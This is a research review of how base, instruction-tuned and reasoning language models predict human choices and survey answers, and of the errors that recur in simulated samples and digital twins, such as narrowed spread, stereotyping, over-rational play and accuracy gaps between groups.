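Training a model to be an assistant usually makes it worse at predicting people, if the test is how much probability it gives to what a person actually did. The loss is small on average, though it is larger in newer models. But large assistant models often do better than their base models when researchers ask them what percentage of a group will choose each answer. A poor score on the first kind of test therefore doesn't mean a model contains little information about people.

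### The gap between base and post-trained models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into a product, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or by rewarding correct answers to problems it solves step by step. Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, their large collection of experiment transcripts. They calculated Cohen's *d* between the two models' negative log-likelihoods for each experiment and averaged the results. The post-trained models were worse by an average *d* of 0.11 after instruction-tuning, 0.14 after training to reason and 0.07 after training to process images.

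If both models' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the base model beats one from the instruction-tuned model 53% of the time. Scores vary widely because some responses are much harder to predict than others, so *d* can be small even when instruction tuning makes predictions worse for nearly everyone. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, and the gap is about 40% as large as Centaur's improvement on new tasks after training on human choices.

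Instruction-tuned Qwen models have fallen further behind their base models at predicting people, with the gap growing from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the newer assistants aren't necessarily worse at this than the older ones.

The prompt format doesn't explain the gap. Assistants normally receive text with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Binz and colleagues left these markers out because even the instruction-tuned models predicted people better without them, so including them would have made the gap larger.

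### Is it only overconfidence?

Post-training tends to make models more confident in their answers. Overconfidence raises a model's loss, but it doesn't change which option the model picks.

Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate than their base models in experiments with a fixed set of options. Overconfidence alone wouldn't lower accuracy, so post-training must sometimes change which choice a model gives the highest probability. Overconfidence could still account for most of the gap in loss, but this test doesn't measure its share. To find out, researchers could soften each model's probabilities by the amount that best fits some participants, then compare the models on the others.

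Binz and colleagues suggest that people often rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, and that training a model to give correct answers overwrites what it had learned about these shortcuts. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, many people say that the pen costs $1, when it costs 50 cents. If 60% of participants say $1, a model that predicts $1 will match 60% of their answers, while a model that predicts 50 cents will match at most 40%.

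The gap was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics. This explanation fits reasoning well, but careful deliberation seems less relevant to some psycholinguistics tasks, such as judging whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. For psycholinguistics, Binz and colleagues' explanation is that base models are models of human language, and post-training moves them away from that.

### Games with and without a history

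Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether post-training makes models predict what people ought to do. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value over time. In another, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller's description of a product. The researchers counted how often each type of model's probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions, leaving out pairs in which neither model predicted well. They also tested the models on games played only once and on choices between lotteries.

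| Decisions to be predicted | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, negotiation and persuasion: first round | 88 | 130 |
| Bargaining, negotiation and persuasion: later rounds | 169 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won by wide margins. In the bargaining game, their median advantage in correlation was 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion.

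Shapira and colleagues think that people's behavior in one-off decisions is fairly close to what textbooks recommend, which helps post-trained models predict it. Once a game has a history, people retaliate, return favors and hold grudges, and the raters whose preferences shape post-training may disapprove of that. The two kinds of dataset aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers scored one-off decisions against the share of people who chose each option and longer games against individual decisions. Comparing first rounds with later ones avoids this problem and shows the same reversal.

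Another possible explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. Someone who has rejected three offers in a row may well reject the fourth, and a model can predict this without modeling the person's motives. That could also explain much of the gap on Psych-201, where participants often make many choices in a row. If so, the gap there should be small on each participant's first trial and grow as the transcript gets longer.

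### Thinking before predicting

If reasoning leads models to the correct answer instead of the one people would give, letting them reason for longer should make their predictions worse. Hu and colleagues tested this on SimBench, where models estimate how a group's answers are distributed and higher scores are better. They let two models reason for longer and told two others to think step by step.

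| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |

Reasoning neither helped nor hurt much. Hu and colleagues suspect that it makes models deliberate too rationally about answers that people give using heuristics. But the step-by-step prompt didn't help GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, even though it told them to consider how members of the group would reason rather than what the correct answer was.

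The evidence from digital twins is less direct. In the 19 new experiments, Peng and colleagues got better overall results from GPT-4.1 than from GPT-5, which reasons before answering, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Reasoning worsened predictions far more when Asano and colleagues had Qwen3 models predict individual choices. In the overall comparison, adding explicit reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's loss from 0.680 to 1.009, which means the typical probability it gave to the person's actual choice fell from 51% to 36%. The 14-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 0.672 to 0.953. Reasoning also made both models worse in all 12 settings that used the researchers' own linked tasks.

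Rational deliberation is probably not the main reason for this drop. In those 12 settings, giving the models numerical summaries of the participant's behavior worsened their predictions roughly as much, although such summaries don't point to a correct answer. The extra text may have disrupted the models' predictions or made the models overconfident. A model that has just written that a participant will choose C may then give C a probability of 98%, even if its reasoning was doubtful. Averaging the predictions from many separate attempts at reasoning would show whether overconfidence caused the drop.

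### When post-training helps

SimBench also provides evidence against a general loss of knowledge. Among larger models, the instruction-tuned versions scored much higher than the base models, and they gained more from size. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family:

| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
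| 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Instruction-tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions with a strong consensus, but lowered them on the most divisive ones. On a yes-or-no question, it would make no difference when people split about 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction-tuning lowered scores by 1.7 points by making predictions less varied, and raised them by 6.5 points in other ways, probably because the models followed the instructions better.

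Training on human choices can also help. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2, Centaur (the same model fine-tuned on experiments) scored 8.5, and the instruction-tuned version scored 16.6. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people, and its effect depends on what the training rewards.

These comparisons measured the two kinds of model differently. For base models, including Centaur, Hu and colleagues used the probability of each answer as the next word, but they asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages. When they used answer probabilities for the instruction-tuned models too, every model they tested did much worse, and many scored far below zero, the score for predicting equal shares for all options. The instruction-tuned models' advantage therefore depends on asking them to describe the group.

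### Answering as a person and describing people

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want a bypass and 40% don't. A model told to answer as a resident might say yes 97% of the time, so a hundred simulated residents would include about three opponents. Asked what share of residents want the bypass, the same model might say 62%. A model can therefore report the split in opinion accurately without reproducing it when it answers as a resident.

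Several studies have found this kind of difference. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that answer probabilities systematically underestimate how well models can match a group's opinions, and that models may be able to describe a distribution accurately but struggle to sample from it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes another method, in which a model writes out 30 sampled answers at once. It uses percentages stated by the model instead, because the earlier comparison found them more accurate. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), stated percentages match the shape of human opinion, whereas answer probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer.

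*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared asking a model to describe a group's distribution of answers with simulating that distribution by prompting the model repeatedly with information about individuals and pooling its answers. On nine tasks, most general-purpose models were more accurate when they described the distribution. Models that were good at one method tended to be good at the other, but Centaur ranked second at simulating people and last at describing them. A poor description of a group therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks information about it either.

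### What a low likelihood can't show

A standard formula for training on human preferences helps explain how a model could keep its knowledge and still predict badly. The training rewards approved responses but penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose 60% of people reject a stingy offer, and the base model predicts exactly that. If accepting earns one more point of reward than rejecting and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by about 7.4. The model now gives accepting a probability of 83%. Its loss on real people rises from 0.67 to 1.14, and its best guess is wrong for most of them. But anyone who knew the reward could divide the odds by 7.4 and recover the original 60–40 split exactly.

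Real training won't follow this formula exactly, and it may permanently erase some knowledge. Shapira and colleagues argue that the knowledge remains, because post-trained models wouldn't do better on one-off decisions if training had damaged their abilities in general. That is good evidence against general damage, but weaker evidence that the models retain knowledge of how people respond to a history of insults and favors.

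Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't close the gap between base and post-trained models in the bargaining and negotiation games. Base models won 105 comparisons to 3 with this prompt and 101 to 5 with the standard one. But with both prompts, the researchers measured the probability of each decision as the next word, which is the method that makes instruction-tuned models look worst on SimBench. It would be better to ask the post-trained models for the percentage chance that a given player will accept, then compare those figures with the base models' probabilities.

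The evidence that models contain more information than their answers show is also mostly about groups. A model that can predict that 60% of residents want the bypass may not be able to predict whether a particular resident does.

An AI system doesn't have to imitate its overseer to predict what the overseer will approve. If a post-trained model gives low probability to an overseer's actual decisions, it may be bad at predicting them or only bad at imitating them. Asking it directly how likely each decision is, in more than one format, would help show which.

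## Which errors recur across models and studies?

Language models tend to make similar errors when they simulate people. The simulated answers vary too little, are too consistent with one another and follow political lines too closely. Giving a model more information about each person reduces most of these errors, but some remain, most clearly in economic games.

### Eight distortions in a simulated sample

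Park and colleagues checked whole samples of simulated answers against the real ones for eight distortions reported in earlier studies. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.5, which simulated the same 1,052 Americans from demographics and from richer information. The last column shows the share of the gap between the demographic simulations and the real people that the richer information closed.

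| Distortion | What the number measures | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Distance between simulated and real item means, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Narrowed spread | Spread of simulated answers, relative to real ones | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distorted distributions | How many answer options predictions would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
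| Over-linked answers | Average strength of the correlation between two items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Attitudes collapsed onto one dimension | Share of all variation that a single dimension explains | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Size of simulated effects, relative to real ones | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
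| Over-rational play | Excess toward the choice that earns the player most, as a share of the stake | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The first three distortions concern one question at a time. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 5, a simulation that answers 3 for everyone gets the average right but has no spread, and each of its predictions would have to move two options to match the real distribution.

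The next three errors concern how answers go together. Someone's view on taxes predicts their view on divorce only weakly among real people, but much better among simulated people. Claude inferred party affiliation from the interviews about as consistently as people themselves reported it two weeks apart, with a correlation of 0.96 in both cases, but it overestimated how well politics predicts everything else. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the Pew Research Center's tests, where synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

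### Some distortion comes from leaving out the noise

Even a predictor that knew everyone's stable answers would show some of these distortions, because people's actual answers also contain noise. When Park and colleagues asked the same question twice, the interview simulations gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 80% for people. Suppose that 76% of the variance in people's answers is stable, roughly the share estimated from the retest for questions with ordered options. The standard deviation of this predictor's answers would then be √0.76, or about 0.87, times that of real answers. Its correlations between items would also be too strong, because noise weakens the correlations between real answers. The average correlation would rise from 0.12 to about 0.12 ÷ 0.76 = 0.16.

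The simulations with interviews and survey answers had a spread of 0.87. That is too narrow for a simulated crowd, but it isn't necessarily a fault in predictions of individuals. Their average correlation of 0.21 is harder to justify. The decision trees that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers are a fairer comparison than real people, because the trees' predictions also leave out the noise. Correlations between items were 1.45 times as strong as people's in the trees' predictions and 1.74 times as strong in the simulations. By this standard, the language model linked answers about 20% too closely. Given only demographics, it linked them about twice as closely as the trees did.

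Narrow spread also inflates experimental effects measured by Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between group means by the standard deviation. If a simulation gets the difference right but halves the standard deviation, *d* doubles. Researchers who use simulations to plan an experiment could therefore recruit far too few participants, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Overestimating an effect by a factor of 4.9 would make the planned sample about 24 times too small. For one of the five experiments in Park and colleagues' study, on power and trust, the required sample was 145 participants per group based on the real effect, but between two and eight based on the simulated effects.

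The simulations were much better at ranking the effects. Across the five experiments, simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are very few for such a comparison.

Fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same experiments reduced the median ratio from 4.9 to 1.0. But a model fine-tuned with only demographics also seemed to close 86% of the gap. It did so by erasing three of the four clear effects, so the distortion score can improve even when the simulation gets worse.

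### Generic answers and stereotypes

Peng and colleagues found five distortions in their 19 experiments with digital twins: too little individuation, stereotyping, unequal accuracy across groups, ideological biases and hyper-rationality.

The twins' answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they simulated. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin with the full survey record differed from its human by 0.252 on average, but from a simulation with no personal information by only 0.175. It differed even less, by 0.132, from a simulation that had only the person's demographics, which Peng and colleagues interpret as stereotyping. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

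These distances exaggerate the problem somewhat, because people's answers contain noise that no twin could predict. On the original Twin-2K-500 questions, people's answers differed from their own earlier answers by about 0.18. Even an excellent twin could therefore be closer to another simulation than to the person it simulates.

Park and colleagues ran similar tests by counting how often a simulation gave the same answer as the person, a generic simulation and a demographic one:

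| Information about the person | Same as the person | Same as the generic simulation | Same as the demographic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 61% | 75% | |
| Short self-description | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% | 69% |

Both distortions appeared again when the simulations had little information about the person. Both reversed when the simulations had interviews and survey answers, even though noise in people's answers makes that result less likely. When these richer simulations departed from the demographic answer, they matched the person 64% of the time, so most of the departures were improvements. Simulations built from short self-descriptions gained no accuracy by departing from it.

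The stereotyping reversed only when simulations had both interviews and survey answers. With just one of the two, they still agreed slightly more with the demographic prediction (72%) than with the person (69%). Peng and colleagues' twins had only survey answers, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The General Social Survey questions also overlapped more with the information in the prompts.

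### Errors that survive better information

Richer information barely changed some of the simulations' choices in economic games. The generic simulation in this table had no information about the player:

| Choice | Generic | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 50% | 54% | 52% | 68% |
| Share contributed in the public goods game | 50% | 56% | 56% | 74% |
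| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The simulations were over-rational in the public goods game but not in the trust game. In the public goods game, each dollar a player contributes returns 50 cents to that player, so keeping everything earns the most, and the simulations contributed less than people did. In the trust game, the money a player sends is tripled, and recipients returned 47% of the total on average. Each dollar sent therefore brought back $1.41, so sending everything earned the most, but the simulations were more cautious than people and sent less.

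In the prisoner's dilemma, the simulations erred in the opposite direction, cooperating too much, and richer information corrected most of this error. Park and colleagues' measure does not capture this improvement because it counts only errors toward the choice that earns the most. When they counted errors in both directions, richer information closed 42% of the gap, and nearly all of that improvement came from this game. The remaining error is better described as a tendency to stay near a default of half the money, whoever the player is. Fine-tuning only replaced this default with a higher one, about 90% in both games.

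Peng and colleagues found clearer signs of excess rationality on other tasks. Their twins got nearly every question with a correct answer right and did better than people on tests of quantitative intuition. They also did not show some familiar human biases unless the experiment was famous. For example, people tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. They may have reproduced the published result without predicting how people would behave in a new situation.

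Predicting people's choices about gambles may be another persistent weakness. Ziems and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably better at predicting choices that reflect aversion to risk. But they note that a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next, so some of the error may come from human inconsistency.

The twins also gave more positive answers about people and technology than their human counterparts did. They were more likely to describe others as fair and trustworthy, more favorable toward hiring by algorithm and less likely to call targeted advertising intrusive. Park and colleagues found a weaker version of the first bias. On an index from −1 to 1 of how favorably people view others, participants averaged −0.16, while simulations given both interviews and survey answers averaged −0.05. Simulations given only interviews were less favorable than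 participants, at −0.24. No version expressed noticeably more confidence in science than participants did, although that isn't a direct test of attitudes to technology.

The simulations had almost no partisan lean on average. On 92 questions related to ideology, the demographic simulations were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal and the most detailed ones were 0.01 too conservative. These averages can hide large errors, because a simulation that makes liberals too liberal and conservatives too conservative by the same amount has no average lean.

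Peng and colleagues suggest that such biases could come from the training text, training on human feedback, or a developer's standing instructions. None of these explanations requires the model to have a goal, so the patterns alone aren't evidence of one.

### People who are harder to predict

Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues measured the difference between the best- and worst-predicted groups and, crucially, did the same for how consistently people repeated their own answers. These are the gaps on the General Social Survey, in percentage points:

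| Groups compared by | Demographic simulations | Interview and survey answers | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

When the model had richer information, no gap in accuracy between groups was larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered. The least predictable groups, such as people without a high school diploma and those with household incomes under $10,000, also changed their own answers most. Much of what looks like unfair treatment by the model may therefore be noise in people's answers. The education figures are somewhat uncertain because only 2.3% of participants, about 24 people, had not finished high school.

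Richer information didn't narrow every gap. The gap by race was larger with interviews alone (3.6 points) than with demographics alone (1.8 points). Gender made almost no difference in any version.

Peng and colleagues' twins predicted moderates relatively well, but Park and colleagues' richest simulations were least accurate for them. This may be because Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, which raises accuracy scores for people who answer near the middle of a scale, while Park and colleagues counted only exact matches.

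*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins in Pew's tests were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Pew also says that earlier studies represented Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones. The near-zero partisan lean that Park and colleagues found is compatible with these results, because a model can be wrong about Republicans more often without consistently erring in a liberal direction.

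Simulations can also produce false differences between groups. Park and colleagues made 30 comparisons across the five experiments to check whether experimental effects differed by ideology, party, gender, race, age or education. Real participants showed two reliable differences, about as many as chance would produce. The simulations that used interviews and survey answers showed 12, and participants showed no reliable difference in 11 of those cases. Some of the 11 may be real differences that the human sample was too small to detect.

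Models have less to learn from when a population rarely appears in their training text, as with the World Values Survey respondents in Myanmar and Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues suspect a similar problem in experiments that include people with amnesia or mental illness, where increasing scale helped less. A longer interview could help a model predict one such person, but it wouldn't supply the general knowledge needed to interpret their answers.

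### Questions that are harder to predict

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested which questions models get right, using data from a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They sampled 500 people for each of two tasks, built personas from answers given before 2023, and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict the same people's later answers.

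On the panel's recurring questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no personal information, while the best combination of model and persona matched 53.6%. Giving a model the person's most relevant earlier answers mattered more than the choice of model. The match between predicted and real distributions of answers improved much more than the match with individuals' answers.

The researchers then sorted questions by how much people disagreed, and people by how unusual their answers were. Predictions were best for people with common answers on questions with little disagreement, where the F1 score was about 0.75. Scores were lower for questions with more disagreement and for people with more unusual answers.

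Much of this pattern is unavoidable, because guessing the most common answer works best where people agree and fails for anyone with a rare answer. Jia and colleagues left out a baseline that always predicts the most common answer, because researchers wouldn't know that answer before running a survey. Their result therefore shows where personas can be useful, but not how much the models learned about individuals.

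The simulated answers also failed to reproduce the types of people in the panel. The researchers grouped people by the similarity of their real answers, then by the similarity of their simulated answers, and the two groupings usually matched little better than chance. Accuracy differed little by gender, age or household stage, but the researchers didn't compare groups by ideology, education or income, where the other studies found larger gaps.

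Subject matter made a difference too. The predicted distributions were closest to the real ones for family, politics, values and religion, and furthest for personality, social life and leisure. Park and colleagues' simulations with interviews and survey answers also had trouble with personality:

| Type of question | Simulations' exact matches | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behavior | 81% | 85% |
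| Political attitudes and votes | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 69% | 79% |
| Descriptions of oneself, such as health and happiness | 68% | 76% |
| Individual personality items | 47% | 57% |

People were least consistent on the personality items as well, so subjective questions are hard to predict partly because people's own answers to them are unstable. More answer options also make an exact match less likely.

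Peng and colleagues found that twins were worse at telling people apart when one answer was more socially acceptable, and the twins' answers seemed to lean toward that one. The twins also did worse on political outcomes, in contrast to the Dutch results. But matching the overall distribution of political opinions is a different task from ranking individuals, and only some of the 19 experiments included political outcomes.

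Models predict answers to new questions less accurately than answers to familiar ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated polls with real ones for the survey company Verasight. One system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Larger models and more data didn't help. Verasight has an interest in surveys of real people, and three of the researchers behind Park and colleagues' study have an interest in simulations because they cofounded the simulation company Simile after collecting their data.

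Researchers can partly predict these errors before asking anyone. Jia and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether GPT-5.4's answer would match the person's, using the question's subject and format and the person's background. It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with about 53% for always predicting a match. Accuracy rose to 75.7% when the statistical model also used how much people disagreed on the question and how unusual each person's answers were.
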